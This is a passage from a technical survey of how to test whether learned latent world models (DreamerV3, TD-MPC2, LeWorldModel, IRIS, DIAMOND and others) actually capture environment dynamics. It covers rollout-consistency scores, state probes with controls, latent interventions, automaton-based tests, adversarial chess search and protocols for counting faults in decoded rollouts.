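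DreamerV3 may have had another disadvantage because each rollout starts at the beginning of an episode, when the model's memory has had little time to build up. Hao and colleagues found that the same dynamics model predicted Cheetah much better after five real steps than after one.

How far ahead an agent looks also matters. In the baseline setting that Francisco and colleagues used, TD-MPC2 trains on three-step rollouts, so its predictions can still be good enough for its own planner even if its LRC is poor at 10 or 30 steps. A poor LRC at those horizons is a reason for caution about using the same dynamics as a simulator.

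LeWorldModel's low return is harder to explain. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tried decoding the state from each predicted latent and summing its distance from the goal over the whole rollout. This gave higher returns than the model's usual comparison of the last latent with the goal, so they used it throughout, with the best of several planners. LeWorldModel's return of 151 therefore already reflects a fairly generous search. The version with state inputs had the same choice of planners and reached 757, so the planners alone are unlikely to explain the low return.

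### Supplying the missing velocities

One possible explanation for the gap between states and images is that velocity is harder to decode from image latents than position. A probe on LeWorldModel's image latents had an error only slightly above 1% of the control's for position, but about 10% for velocity.

To test whether this was the cause, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider retrained the cart-pole models with the true velocities of the cart and pole added to the image features. During the test the models received velocities only at the start of a rollout, and the latent dynamics had to carry them forward. The researchers also retrained TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel with one frame instead of three.

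| Model | LRC at 10 steps, images only | LRC with velocities | Velocity error, images only | Velocity error with velocities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2, three frames | 29.6% | 80.8% | 11.5% | 1.9% |
| TD-MPC2, one frame | 27.7% | 79.5% | 130.6% | 1.8% |
| LeWorldModel, three frames | 96.7% | 99.6% | 10.2% | 1.3% |
| LeWorldModel, one frame | 79.4% | 99.3% | 130.4% | 1.3% |
| DreamerV3 | 63.8% | 37.9% | 9.5% | 8.1% |

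This experiment distinguishes between information the input lacks and what the model fails to learn. For TD-MPC2, most of the loss at ten steps came from the missing velocities. But even with one frame and the true velocities as input, the LRC dropped from 79.5% at ten steps to 5.0% at 30, compared with 83.4% for TD-MPC2 with the full state as input. Something else about images makes the dynamics harder to learn.

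The velocities did not help DreamerV3. According to the paper's text, they had no effect, but the model's LRC at ten steps fell from 63.8% to 37.9%, and its return also fell. The researchers suggest that this may be partly due to the model's design, in which the posterior receives the velocities with each new observation but the prior, which produces the rollout, does not.

The one-frame LeWorldModel scored 79.4% even though a probe found no velocity information in its latents. Because its encoder left out velocity, the prediction targets did too, and the dynamics model only had to predict where things would be. The test episodes may also have made this easier because they start almost at rest. If motion from such positions is usually slow in the training data, a model can learn to predict slow motion and make only small errors over ten steps, even without information about the initial velocity.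 Starting some rollouts in the middle of an episode would be a harder test.

Better velocities did not reliably raise the return. With one frame and true velocities, TD-MPC2's return was 865, about the same as before. LeWorldModel's return rose from 151 to 178 with three frames and from 171 to 195 with one. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider attribute this to the horizon, because 30 steps do not cover a whole swing-up. They give the length of 30 steps as 0.3 seconds, but Schmidt and colleagues list 50 steps per second for cart-pole, which makes it 0.6 seconds.

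Scores close to 100% can also look similar when the unexplained variation differs greatly. At 30 steps, one-frame LeWorldModel with true velocities had an LRC of 94.4%, against 99.9% for the version with the full state. The unexplained variation was therefore 5.6% for the one-frame version, more than 50 times the 0.1% for the full-state version. A planner that searches through many long action sequences may well be sensitive to that difference.

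### Scrambling the state

Images also differ from states in that they show positions only indirectly, through a complicated nonlinear transformation that an encoder has to undo. To study this without losing information, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider replaced the cart-pole images with a scrambled version of the five numbers that describe the state: the cart's position and velocity, the sine and cosine of the pole's angle, and its angular velocity.

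The scrambler is a fixed random network of zero to three layers. Each layer mixes the five numbers linearly, and between layers a function keeps positive values unchanged and divides negative ones by five. Every step is invertible, so the scrambled numbers determine the state exactly. The researchers kept only mixing matrices that are relatively easy to invert numerically, and they trained models from scratch at each depth.

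LeWorldModel's LRC and return fell together as the number of scrambling layers increased. It solved the task with no scrambling and with one layer, but failed with two or three. The nonlinear function acts only between layers, so one layer is a linear mixture and the failures began with the first nonlinearity. The probe's position error rose from about 0.5% with one layer to above 1.5% with two. It was slightly above 1% with real images, where the planner also failed.

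Missing information cannot explain these failures, because a perfect encoder could have recovered the state at every depth. In these cases, the network did not learn to recover it with the training objective used. This is the paper's clearest evidence that observability is only part of the problem. It is less certain how far this result applies to images. A camera image is a much larger input than five mixed numbers, but its structure, with objects that keep their shape as they move, might make some things easier to learn.

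Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested only three families of model, on simple, deterministic and continuous tasks. They present their results as controlled counterexamples to the assumption that successful control implies an accurate model, and do not claim that every latent world model fails in these ways.

In a random environment, even a perfect model's LRC will be below 100%, because the model cannot predict chance events. For the bouncing ball, a perfect model's average prediction equals the average target, so its LRC is 0. Schmidt and colleagues saw this ceiling in simulations of 71 chaotic systems, where adding more noise to the motion lowered the LRC. As an alternative, they fitted a linear map from the latents to the true state and compared the model's rollouts with the true ones after that correction. At high noise levels, this score approached 100% for the typical system, even though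 the LRC could not. Unlike the LRC, it requires access to the true state.

### Training for accurate latent dynamics

If the usual training objectives do not produce faithful latents, researchers can try others. The same research group published World2vec two days after the LRC paper. Like LeWorldModel, World2vec learns without rewards or a decoder, but it makes two main changes.

The first is to train on long rollouts instead of single steps. World2vec predicts 10 to 40 steps ahead and penalises the error at every one of them. The second concerns the form of the dynamics. The network predicts the rate at which the latent is changing, and the model multiplies that by the length of a time step and adds it to the current latent:

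ẑₜ₊₁ = zₜ + Δt · f(zₜ, aₜ)

One version prevents collapse with SIGReg, as LeWorldModel does. The other is contrastive, so it prevents collapse by pushing the latents of different observations apart. The table compares the contrastive version with a baseline that trains on single steps. All models learned from images of random behaviour, and both LRC and EQA are for predictions one second ahead.

| Task | Baseline LRC | Baseline return | World2vec LRC | World2vec EQA | World2vec return |
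|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 69.0% | 3 | 99.8% | 87.5% | 826 |
| Reacher, 25 steps per second | 38.4% | 56 | 99.0% | 97.3% | 618 |
| Cart-pole | 0.0% | 154 | 97.7% | 39.0% | 232 |

Long rollouts account for much of the improvement. In the SIGReg version, lengthening the training rollouts from one step to 20 raised the LRC from 59.3% to 90.2% on the pendulum and from 61.5% to 98.7% on Reacher. TD-MPC2 shows a similar tendency. When Francisco and colleagues trained it on rollouts of one, three and five steps, its skill scores for predicting the pendulum 25 steps ahead were −0.42, −0.01 and 0.07 respectively, although the last two are too close to tell apart with five seeds.

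The change to the dynamics makes less difference to the best results. When the latent had as many dimensions as the true state, the contrastive version reached an average LRC of 95.1% with discrete steps, compared with 95.7% for the rate-of-change form. But predicting a rate lets the user change the time step after training. Schmidt and colleagues ran a Reacher model trained at 10 steps per second at 50 steps per second by reducing Δt. In the episode they show, the return was 952, compared with 903 at 10 steps per second.

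Accurate latent dynamics coincided with good control on the pendulum and Reacher, but not on cart-pole. There, the return was only 232 even though the LRC was 97.7% over a full second, well beyond the 0.6 seconds of the earlier test. This may be partly because the planner predicted only 0.48 seconds ahead. The low EQA suggests that the latents may also have matched in broad outline but missed details that control requires.

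Results from the scrambled cart-pole fit the second explanation. With one layer of scrambling, world2vec had a lower LRC of about 90%, a much higher EQA of 75–85%, and a return of about 850. Even with five layers, the return was around 700, while the one-step baselines stayed between 200 and 300. So a different way of training avoids most of the failures that Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found with nonlinear inputs. The contrast with images is only suggestive, because the inputs differed in many ways besides their EQA.

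The researchers also replaced the neural network in the dynamics with a short polynomial equation, using a method called SINDy. On the 71 chaotic systems, SINDy predicted about as well as a network. A person can also read the learned equation and compare it with the true one, which isn't possible with a score based on latents.

### Why good LRC can go with bad planning

The result that most challenges LRC as a guide to control is in the appendix to *world2vec*. Schmidt and colleagues trained two versions of LeWorldModel on Reacher recordings made with random actions, one on the data released with the original model and the other on their own data. They then computed the LRC of both versions on test episodes from their own data.

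| LeWorldModel trained on | LRC at 1 second | EQA | Goals reached, 25 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.0% | 4.7% | 81.6% |
| Schmidt and colleagues' data | 95.2% | 85.6% | 14.7% |

The version with the excellent LRC planned badly, while the one with an LRC of zero reached most of its goals. EQA was no better at predicting planning success. The researchers attribute the zero LRC of the version trained on the original data to the test set, which came from a different source than its training data. That score shows that the model did not transfer to those recordings, but it could still be accurate on the kind of data it was trained on.

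They suspect that the other version generalises poorly. The test episodes used random actions, but a planner picks unusual action sequences that lead to states rarely seen in random behaviour, where the learned dynamics may be wrong. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also disputes the common assumption that lower prediction error on held-out data means better control.

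Planning can also fail because the planner scores its options by the last predicted latent alone. Huang, Ding and colleagues (2026) found in *Traj-LeWM* that action sequences with the same start and goal and similar predicted endpoints could turn out differently when the agent carried them out. They added a learned cost for the whole predicted path, which raised the success rate by 3 to 14 percentage points on four simulated tasks, and from 50% to 70% on 20 tasks with a real robot arm. Training with that cost also changed the encoder, so the gain did not come from better scoring alone.

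A tester can check the generalisation explanation directly by letting the planner act in the real environment, recording those episodes, and computing the LRC on them and on random episodes. If the score is high on random episodes but drops sharply on the planner's own, the learned dynamics fail in the states that planning reaches. If it stays high on both, the fault is more likely to be in the planner, its objective, or something the encoder left out.

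## Testing whether the latents hold the true state

Testing latent rollout consistency cannot detect what the encoder has left out, so a tester also needs to probe the latents for the true state. This requires a record of that state, which usually means working in a simulator or a game.

### How to train and check a probe

1. Freeze the world model and run it on episodes that come with a record of the true state.
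2. Save the latent at every step, and set aside whole episodes for the final test.
3. For each variable, such as the cart's position or the pole's angular velocity, train a linear probe and a small neural network.
4. Score both on the episodes set aside, usually by R squared.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with the controls in the table below.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained their probes on 80% of the episodes and tested them on the other 20%. Their nonlinear probe had two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. A probe for an angle needs two targets, the angle's sine and cosine, because 359 degrees and 1 degree are almost the same direction but far apart as numbers.

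A linear probe estimates a variable as a weighted sum of the latent's coordinates, so it can miss a variable that a nonlinear probe recovers, as in the scrambled cart-pole planner. However, *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) points out that a nonlinear probe's results are harder to interpret because they depend more on the probe's own capacity. A large enough probe could find the ball in a raw image by itself, and its success would show nothing about the world model.

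| Control | What a high score would mean |
|---|---|
| Raw pixels | The variable was easy to read before the model did anything |
| Untrained network | The network preserves the variable without any learning |
| Shuffled labels | The test is faulty, for example because training data leaked into it |

Each control needs as much tuning as the main probe, and enough data. In *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, Ghorbani (2026) probed models that generate human movement from text to predict how well balanced the finished movement would be. When trained on movements from 25 text prompts, a linear probe on a layer of 512 numbers scored well below a single number computed from the model's draft of the movement. With 200 prompts, the result reversed and the probe scored higher.

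As a positive control, Ghorbani also hid an artificial signal in the layer, just strong enough to raise R squared by 0.005, and the procedure detected it. Without a check like this, a tester who finds nothing can't tell whether the information is missing or the test is too weak.

### What a good score shows

If a probe scores well on held-out episodes, the latents contain the variable or something closely correlated with it. For example, if the cart in the recordings always moves right when it is on the left half of the track, a probe can guess its direction there from its position alone. Varied recordings reduce this problem.

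A good probe score does not show that the latent dynamics use the variable or change it correctly, as the cart-pole planner with noisy dynamics illustrates. A tester can learn something about the dynamics by also applying the trained probe to predicted latents. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider did this with their cart-pole models, the decoded trajectories drifted away from the real ones within 30 steps for all three models trained on images. The errors were largest at high velocities, where the system changes fastest. Unlike latent rollout consistency, this test gives errors in degrees and metres. But a probe trained on encoded latents may be inaccurate on predicted ones if the two differ, so some of the error could come from the probe.

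*Delta-JEPA* (2026) probes frozen encoders for the change in state as well as the state itself. Probing for the change is useful because a latent might encode an object's position in the scene well, but too coarsely to recover its small movement from one step to the next.

A poor score is also ambiguous, because the variable may be missing from the latent or stored in a form that the probe cannot read. The conclusion that it is missing is firmer when a nonlinear probe fails and there is a known reason for the failure, as when velocities are decoded from a single frame.

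### Finding the ball in Breakout and Pong

Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed IRIS and DIAMOND on two Atari games. Zhang used 10,000 frames per game and took the true positions and scores from the console's memory. Linear and nonlinear probes were trained on every layer and evaluated by five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set. The table gives R squared for Breakout at each model's best layer.

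| Input to the probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels, linear | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, linear | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, nonlinear | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, linear | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, nonlinear | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

A linear probe can read the paddle and the score from the raw pixels, so we learn little about the models from the near-perfect results for these two, and only the results for the ball are informative. If the ball were equally likely to be anywhere on the screen, the horizontal R squared of 0.85 would mean a typical error of about 11% of the screen's width, and the vertical R squared of 0.58 would mean an error of about 19% of its height. R squared also drops if the ball's height varies less in the recordings, so the lower vertical score doesn't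 necessarily mean that the models locate the ball less precisely in that direction.

In Pong, linear probes located the ball with an R squared of 0.97 for IRIS and 0.98 for DIAMOND. Zhang suggests that Pong is easier because its screen has no bricks and fewer objects.

The raw-pixel control for the ball is less convincing than it looks. On a black screen containing only a ball, a weighted sum of the pixels gives the ball's position exactly, so a linear probe should be able to score much higher than −1.31. The probe probably overfitted, because it had thousands of inputs and only 8,000 training frames. The shuffled-label control also suggests overfitting, since it scored about −0.5 and a well-regularised probe would score close to 0. Zhang does not state whether the folds kept whole episodes together. If they did not, the models' scores may be too high.

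For IRIS, the ball result mostly reflects the part of the model that compresses images. Probes on the layers that turn an image into tokens already scored 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the transformer, which does the predicting, added only 0.02. Zhang interprets this to mean that the tokens record where things are and the transformer handles how they change. Probes for single-frame positions cannot test whether the transformer does this. The probes also did not test for the ball's velocity, which is part of the true state, so even perfect scores would not have shown that the models keep the whole state.

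DIAMOND shows that probe scores can vary widely with the layer and the type of probe. A linear probe for the ball's horizontal position scored as low as −1.45 in the early layers but 0.81 at the network's narrowest point. In one later layer, the linear probe scored −0.27 and a nonlinear probe scored 0.91.

### Physics inside video models

Researchers have also probed large video models, most of which do not take actions as input. The results are relevant to choosing which layer to probe and what to compare it with.

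In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) studied V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, two encoders that learn by filling in hidden parts of a video. They used linear probes to distinguish physically possible videos from impossible ones, in which an object might vanish or change shape. In V-JEPA 2, accuracy was close to chance in the early layers, rose sharply to 85–95% about a third of the way through the network, and fell again towards the output. Probing only the last layer would therefore have underrated the encoder. In a latent world model, however, the most important layer to probe is the one that feeds the latent dynamics, because a rollout cannot use information that an earlier layer holds but the latent lacks.

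Joseph and colleagues also found that the encoders represent the direction of motion almost separately from whether a video is possible. Only 7–13% of the space that the possible-or-impossible probes used overlapped with the space for direction. So a network can represent a physical variable without using it for a judgement that seems to depend on it.

Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) studied video diffusion models in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*. They ran the noise-removal process backwards from real videos and trained linear probes on the models' internal states along the way. For the smallest version of one model, WAN, the probes classified single videos as possible or impossible with 81% average accuracy. Other linear probes recovered a thrown ball's starting position with an R squared of at least 0.99 and its starting velocity with at least 0.88, depending on the model.

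The same kind of probe did no better than chance on the compressed video that these models take as input. Esmati and colleagues conclude that the diffusion model itself constructs the physical signal. Ghorbani disputes this. A network computes its internal states from its input, so they can make the input's information about a particular video easier to read but cannot add to it.

To show that the signal was already in the compressed video, Ghorbani divided it into a grid of four by four regions and measured how much each region changed from frame to frame, ignoring the sign. A linear probe on those numbers picked out the impossible video in 78% of matched pairs, although every linear probe on the unaltered input had stayed close to chance. The network may still add something useful. On single videos, which are harder than pairs, Ghorbani's best version reached only 62%, compared with 81%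 for the network, though the comparison is rough because the test videos differed.

The same argument applies to latent world models. An encoder can keep or lose the information its observations contain about the present scene, and can make that information easier or harder to use, but it can't add to it. A raw-pixel control therefore tests whether the encoder has made a variable easier to read, not whether the pixels contain it.

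Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) ran one of the more carefully controlled studies of this kind, *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* They made simulated videos of rolling, colliding and thrown objects, 200 for each scenario, and kept each video entirely in either the training or the test data. With shuffled labels, their probes had an average R squared of −0.056, which is close to zero, as it should be in a sound test. Probes on the network's internal states beat probes on its input by 0.40 to 0.69 for gravity and the launch angle of a thrown object, even when the input contained little noise. Both kinds of probe were linear, so Ghorbani's objection applies here too.

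Kneifl and colleagues also checked whether the probes had learned physics or the appearance of the training scenes. They changed the floor, the object, the camera angle or the number of balls, then adjusted only each probe's scale and offset, using ten videos of the new scene. The median R squared fell from 0.98 to 0.88 for Wan 2.1 and from 0.98 to 0.91 for CogVideoX-1.5, but from 0.84 to 0.30 for Open-Sora 2.0. A tester could apply the same check to a latent world model by training the probe on one version of an environment and testing it on another. Kneifl and colleagues stress that their probes read physical states and do not test whether the model has learned the law that connects them.

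### Shifting a latent and checking what changes

To test whether a model uses a variable, a researcher can alter the variable inside the model and see whether the output changes. Zhang tried this with IRIS, shifting the hidden state by increasing amounts along the direction given by a linear probe's weights, in which the probe's reading rises fastest. Zhang then measured how far the predicted probabilities of the next tokens moved, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The correlation between the size of the shift and this divergence was at least 0.96 for every variable. Zhang takes this as confirmation that the model uses the variables.

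The correlation is weak evidence for that. The divergence is zero with no shift and can only increase from there, so shifting along almost any direction that affects the output would give a similar result. Zhang reports no comparison with random directions.

The more serious problem is that a larger shift can change the output more without changing it correctly. If the shift represents moving the ball ten pixels to the right, the next predicted frame should show the ball about ten pixels further right and the bricks unchanged. A model that erased the ball instead would also pass Zhang's test. Zhang acknowledges that shifting along a single direction is a coarse intervention.

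Kneifl and colleagues tested whether changing a model's internal states at least changes its output in the expected direction. They took generated videos in which a ball rolled left and pushed the internal states towards "right". This reversed the ball's motion in some videos for all three models, and more often than adding a text instruction to roll right did. As a control, they pushed the states towards "left", which reversed the motion in none of the videos.

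A failed shift does not prove much either, because a model may spread one variable over many dimensions. Joseph and colleagues tried to change the direction of motion represented in a video encoder. When they shifted the representation along one probe direction, the average error was more than 80 degrees. When they shifted it along all the probe directions they had found, the error fell below 0.5 degrees. However, they measured the error by decoding the direction of motion from the altered representation, which does not show how a predicted future would change.

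Francisco and colleagues compared the response with the correct one. They altered the latents of the TD-MPC2 pendulum models whose trajectory scores appear above, rolled the models forward, and used the linear map to turn the results into observations. They made the corresponding change in the simulator and computed

relative error = ‖Δŷₖ − Δyₖ‖ / (‖Δyₖ‖ + δ)

where Δŷₖ is how much the change altered the model's prediction after k steps, Δyₖ is how much it altered the simulator's result, and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

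Suppose the nudge should move the pendulum by 10 degrees after ten steps. A model that predicts 12 degrees has a relative error of 0.2, and one that predicts no movement has an error of 1. A model that predicts 25 degrees has an error of 1.5, and so does one that predicts 5 degrees in the wrong direction.

| Training setting | 5 steps | 10 steps | 25 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 1.00 | 1.61 | 2.09 |
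| Shorter training rollouts | 0.94 | 1.50 | 2.27 |
| Longer training rollouts | 1.05 | 1.57 | 1.95 |
| Smaller latent | 0.92 | 1.38 | 1.93 |
| Larger latent | 0.89 | 1.42 | 1.89 |
| No added noise | 0.84 | 1.29 | 1.73 |
| More added noise | 1.03 | 1.45 | 2.03 |

At 10 and 25 steps, every setting did worse on average than a model that predicted no response. At five steps, two of the seven settings still did worse, with errors above 1, and the best, at 0.84, did only slightly better. The setting without added noise had the smallest errors on this test but the lowest trajectory score at five steps, so following a recorded path and responding correctly to a change are evidently different abilities.

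Francisco and colleagues say that their result depends on how they altered and read the latents. The linear map can miss what the latents encode nonlinearly. They also altered the latents only along the directions in which the encoder responds most strongly to changes in its input, and the relevant dynamics may lie partly outside those directions. The test was also hard because the pendulum was spinning faster than random actions could make it spin, so the states were unlike most of the training data, and because the encoder might never produce a latent like the altered ones.

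A tester can avoid the last problem by setting the pendulum to the nudged state in the simulator instead, then encoding the new observation and rolling the model forward. This tests whether the encoder and the dynamics together respond correctly, but it no longer shows which part of the latent carries the variable.

*Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) uses a stricter test. It alters a model's hidden state once and lets the model run for 12 steps without further help. The rollout must then match the simulator's version of the altered future on several criteria fixed beforehand, including whether the intended change happened, whether everything else stayed the same, and whether the result is physically valid.

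### Different histories, same state

In a game or on a map with finitely many states, a tester can compare the model's predictions after different histories instead of using probes. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces two such tests for worlds that are deterministic finite automata, which have a finite set of states and a rule that gives the next state for every state and legal action.

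A small example is a corridor of four squares, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right. A walker starts on square 1 and can move left (L) or right (R), but a move off either end is illegal.

| History | Current square | Legal pairs of next moves |
|---|---|---|
| R | 2 | LR, RL, RR |
| RRL | 2 | LR, RL, RR |
| RR | 3 | LL, LR, RL |

R and RRL both lead to square 2, so a model should allow the same continuations after each. Vafa and colleagues call this test sequence compression. Their sequence distinction test uses histories that lead to different squares, such as R and RR. Here the model should allow the continuation RR only after R, and the continuation LL only after RR.

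Checking a single move would not be enough to distinguish squares 2 and 3, because both L and R are legal from each. A model that always allows both moves, regardless of position, would be right about the next move on both squares. In a corridor of 1,000 squares, it would be right on 998 of them. The Myhill–Nerode theorem guarantees that, for any two different states in an automaton with no redundant states, some sequence of moves is legal from one but not the other, though that sequence may have to be long.

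The two tests resemble the conditions for a faithful model. Distinction corresponds to the rule that different states never share a latent. Compression checks that the model's predictions depend only on the current state, not on how the agent reached it. A model with a memory, such as DreamerV3, could fail this test. Compression is more lenient than comparing latents, because two latents can differ as long as they lead to the same predictions. A tester could apply both tests to an action-conditioned model by comparing predicted observations instead of legal moves. Comparing legal moves would miss anything that never affects which actions are legal, such as the lamp beside the cart.

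Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi trips in Manhattan, whose street network has 4,580 intersections. Some models learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes on a map with randomly altered distances, and some from random walks.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Current intersection decoded by a probe | Compression | Distinction | Valid routes with 10% detours |
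|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Altered shortest | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

The compression score is the share of cases in which the model allowed the same continuations after two histories that led to the same state. The distinction score is the share of continuations valid after one history but not another that the model also allowed after only the first. For the last column, the researchers replaced one turn in ten with a random legal turn and counted how often the model still reached the destination by a valid route.

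All three models scored very well on the first two measures, but the two trained on shortest routes rarely gave consistent predictions for the same state and could not recover from detours. The probe shows that their internal states encoded the current intersection, but their predictions did not depend on it consistently. The model trained on random walks did much better, as one would expect if broad data help a model learn the dynamics and not just good routes.

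Vafa and colleagues also tested language models. GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle they gave it but had a compression score of only 0.21. These 2024 results don't indicate how current models would do, but they are still good evidence that a model can succeed at a task, and even pass a state probe, while making inconsistent predictions.

### Searching for a sequence that breaks the model

The tests by Vafa and colleagues have two practical weaknesses. A language model gives every continuation some probability, so the tester has to choose a threshold above which a continuation counts as allowed. The researchers used 1% for each step and checked other values. The tests also sample states at random, so they may miss rare failures.

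Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, search for failures instead. They trained 24 transformers on chess games, using six datasets and four training objectives, and tested whether each model was sound, meaning it never chooses an illegal move. An adversary plays White and at each turn picks the legal move after which the model gives the highest probability to some illegal reply. If the model ever chooses an illegal reply, it is not sound. The method needs no threshold and works in worlds too complicated for a finite automaton, but failing to find an illegal reply does not prove that a model is sound.

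None of the 24 models was sound. Those trained on the three largest datasets chose legal moves at least 99.75% of the time in ordinary test games. Even so, the adversary forced an illegal move in at least 97% of its games against each of the four models trained on ten million random games.

A model trained on 16 million human games seemed much stronger when games began with openings from its training data. The adversary succeeded in just under 40% of these games, and a White player making random legal moves succeeded in only 11%. But when each player began with 30 random legal moves, the adversary succeeded in 86% of games. The model had learned which moves are legal in familiar positions better than it had learned the rules.

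For an action-conditioned world model, the equivalent would be to search legal action sequences for the largest difference between the model's prediction and the simulator's result. This search can find errors that an average over random test episodes would hide, but it does not show how often an agent would encounter them.

Balogh and Jelasity also trained a linear probe to read the board from each model's last layer. If the models chose their moves using the board the probe reads, making the probe's reading less accurate should lead to more illegal moves. A second adversary chose White's moves to make the reading as inaccurate as possible. Against the 12 models trained on random games, it forced fewer illegal moves than random play did.

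When the attack did succeed against the models trained on the three largest datasets, the illegal move was usually illegal on the decoded board too (81–98% of cases, depending on the model). In those cases, the last layer held enough information to rule out the move, but the model still output it.

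## Inspecting imagined rollouts by eye

Researchers also turn imagined rollouts back into images and watch them. This can reveal faults that nobody thought to measure. In Pong, for example, a viewer can see that the ball vanished halfway to the paddle, while a probe or an error score can show only that the rollout went wrong. But a few good clips are weak evidence that the other rollouts are accurate.

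### Setting decoded frames beside real video

Researchers usually compare imagined rollouts with real ones in an open-loop test. They use the decoder to turn each predicted latent into an image, then set it beside the real frame from the same moment.

Hafner and colleagues present DreamerV3's 45-frame predictions this way for a maze and a four-legged robot. They conclude from the images that the model learns the underlying structure of each environment.

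A few strips of images are weak support for a general claim about a model's dynamics, because readers cannot tell how typical the strips are. Suppose a Pong model loses the ball in four rollouts out of five. A researcher who generates 20 rollouts will get about four that keep the ball, which is enough for a figure.

A rollout can differ from the real video without the model being wrong. If the recorded actions move the camera around a corner into a part of the maze that the starting frames did not show, even a perfect model has to guess what is there. The guess is a mistake only if it contradicts earlier frames or shows something that could never occur in that maze.

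### Five Pong models under an outside policy

Lu and colleagues inspected closed-loop rollouts of their five frozen Pong models, the same models in which new policies had learned to play badly. A publicly available policy trained in the real game chose the actions in all five models for up to 512 steps.

All five models made visible mistakes. The researchers show a seven-frame excerpt for each.

| Model | Fault in the excerpt |
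|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | The ball disappears |
| DIAMOND | The player's paddle disappears |
| TWISTER | The ball and paddle interact in an impossible way |
| Simulus | The ball reverses direction for no reason |
| STORM | The game does not respond properly to the player's actions |

These examples are not a full account of each model's faults. Several models can have the same fault, and TWISTER also drew visual debris around the ball.

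The rollouts looked consistent when the agents' own policies chose the actions. Lu and colleagues explain that each policy had trained together with its model, while the outside player had not and soon reached states less like those the model was trained on. A researcher who shows only rollouts driven by the agent's own policy could make any of these models look like a good copy of Pong.

The study does not report how often each fault occurred, so we cannot use it to rank the models. Later faults in a rollout are also harder to interpret, because the outside player learned from real Pong images and may act erratically once the ball has disappeared. Erratic actions take the model even further from familiar play, so the first fault in a rollout is better evidence about the model than the ones that follow.

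Lu and colleagues repeated the inspection on models trained with and without their extra loss on the ball's pixels. The loss visibly improved the rollouts of DreamerV3, DIAMOND and TWISTER, although some errors remained. STORM still responded unreliably to actions, a problem that drawing the ball better would not be expected to fix.

Visual inspection can miss a change that matters to a policy. With the extra loss, Simulus's rollouts did not clearly improve, yet new policies trained on its images scored 11.7 points higher. The loss applied only to the image tokenizer, which Simulus trains separately from its dynamics. Perhaps the ball became easier for a policy to locate while the model's predictions of its movement stayed about as inaccurate as before.

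### A procedure for counting faults

A tester can make visual inspection much more reliable by fixing the method before seeing any output.

1. Write down the number of rollouts, their horizon and a list of faults.
2. Draw the starting points at random from held-out episodes that cover several policies.
3. For each starting point, prepare the decoded rollout, the real video and a reconstruction, which is what the decoder draws from latents encoded from the real frames.
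4. Give all clips the same length, resolution and frame rate, remove their labels and shuffle them.
5. Have at least two people mark every fault and the step at which it first appears.
6. Report the count for each fault and how often the raters agreed. If the report includes pictures, choose them at random too.

In a closed-loop test, no recording matches the rollout, so the real video has to come from the same policy playing the real game from the same starting point.

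Raters' reports on real clips show how often they find faults that are not there. If they report a vanishing ball in 5% of real clips and 30% of rollouts, the rate of faults due to the model is probably nearer 25%. The fault list needs definitions precise enough for two people to apply the same way. A list for Pong might read as follows.

| Fault | Definition |
|---|---|
| Object vanishes | The ball or a paddle is missing for at least two frames during a rally |
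| Wrong motion | The ball changes direction or speed without touching anything |
| Impossible contact | The ball passes through a paddle or bounces before reaching it |
| Ignored action | The paddle stays still or moves the wrong way, although it has room to move as commanded |

Raters need to see the chosen actions to judge the last fault. An overlay of arrows is enough.

*WorldModelBench*, by Li, Fang and colleagues, is a larger test of this kind for video generators, with 350 prompts from seven application areas, including robotics. It grades how well a video follows its instructions on four levels and checks for five common violations of physics, such as an object changing size. The researchers collected 67,000 human labels on videos from 14 models and used the labels to train an automatic judge, whose error in predicting violations was 9.9% lower than GPT-4o's.

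A few clean rollouts are weak evidence. If a tester watches five random rollouts and sees no fault, the true fault rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. With 30 clean rollouts, the upper limit drops to about 10%, and with 100, to about 3%. These limits apply only to the chosen horizon and mix of policies.

### Letting a person play inside the model

If a model runs fast enough, a person can play inside it. This is a closed-loop test with a human policy, and the person can try something odd on purpose, such as turning away from an object and looking back to see whether it is still there.

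Hafner and colleagues used this test to compare Dreamer 4 with earlier world models of Minecraft. The player received a starting image and one of 16 tasks, then tried to complete the task with mouse and keyboard. The tasks included digging a pit, building a wall, riding a boat and using a furnace.

| Model | Past video the model can use | Frames per second on one GPU | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
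| Lucid-v1 | 1.0 s | 44 | 0 of 16 |
| Oasis, small | 1.6 s | 20 | 0 of 16 |
| Oasis, large | 1.6 s | about 5 | 5 of 16 |
| Dreamer 4 | 9.6 s | 21 | 14 of 16 |

The researchers left out a fifth model, MineWorld, because it generates only two frames per second and needs to know the actions in advance.

The failures are more informative than the totals. In Lucid-v1, the predictions drifted away from the game or ignored what the player did. The large Oasis model let the player place torches and open a door, but building did not work. After the player had placed a few blocks, the model filled in large structures that nobody had built, which Hafner and colleagues call "autocompletion". A single image of such a structure could look normal, so the fault is obvious only to someone who knows which blocks the player placed.

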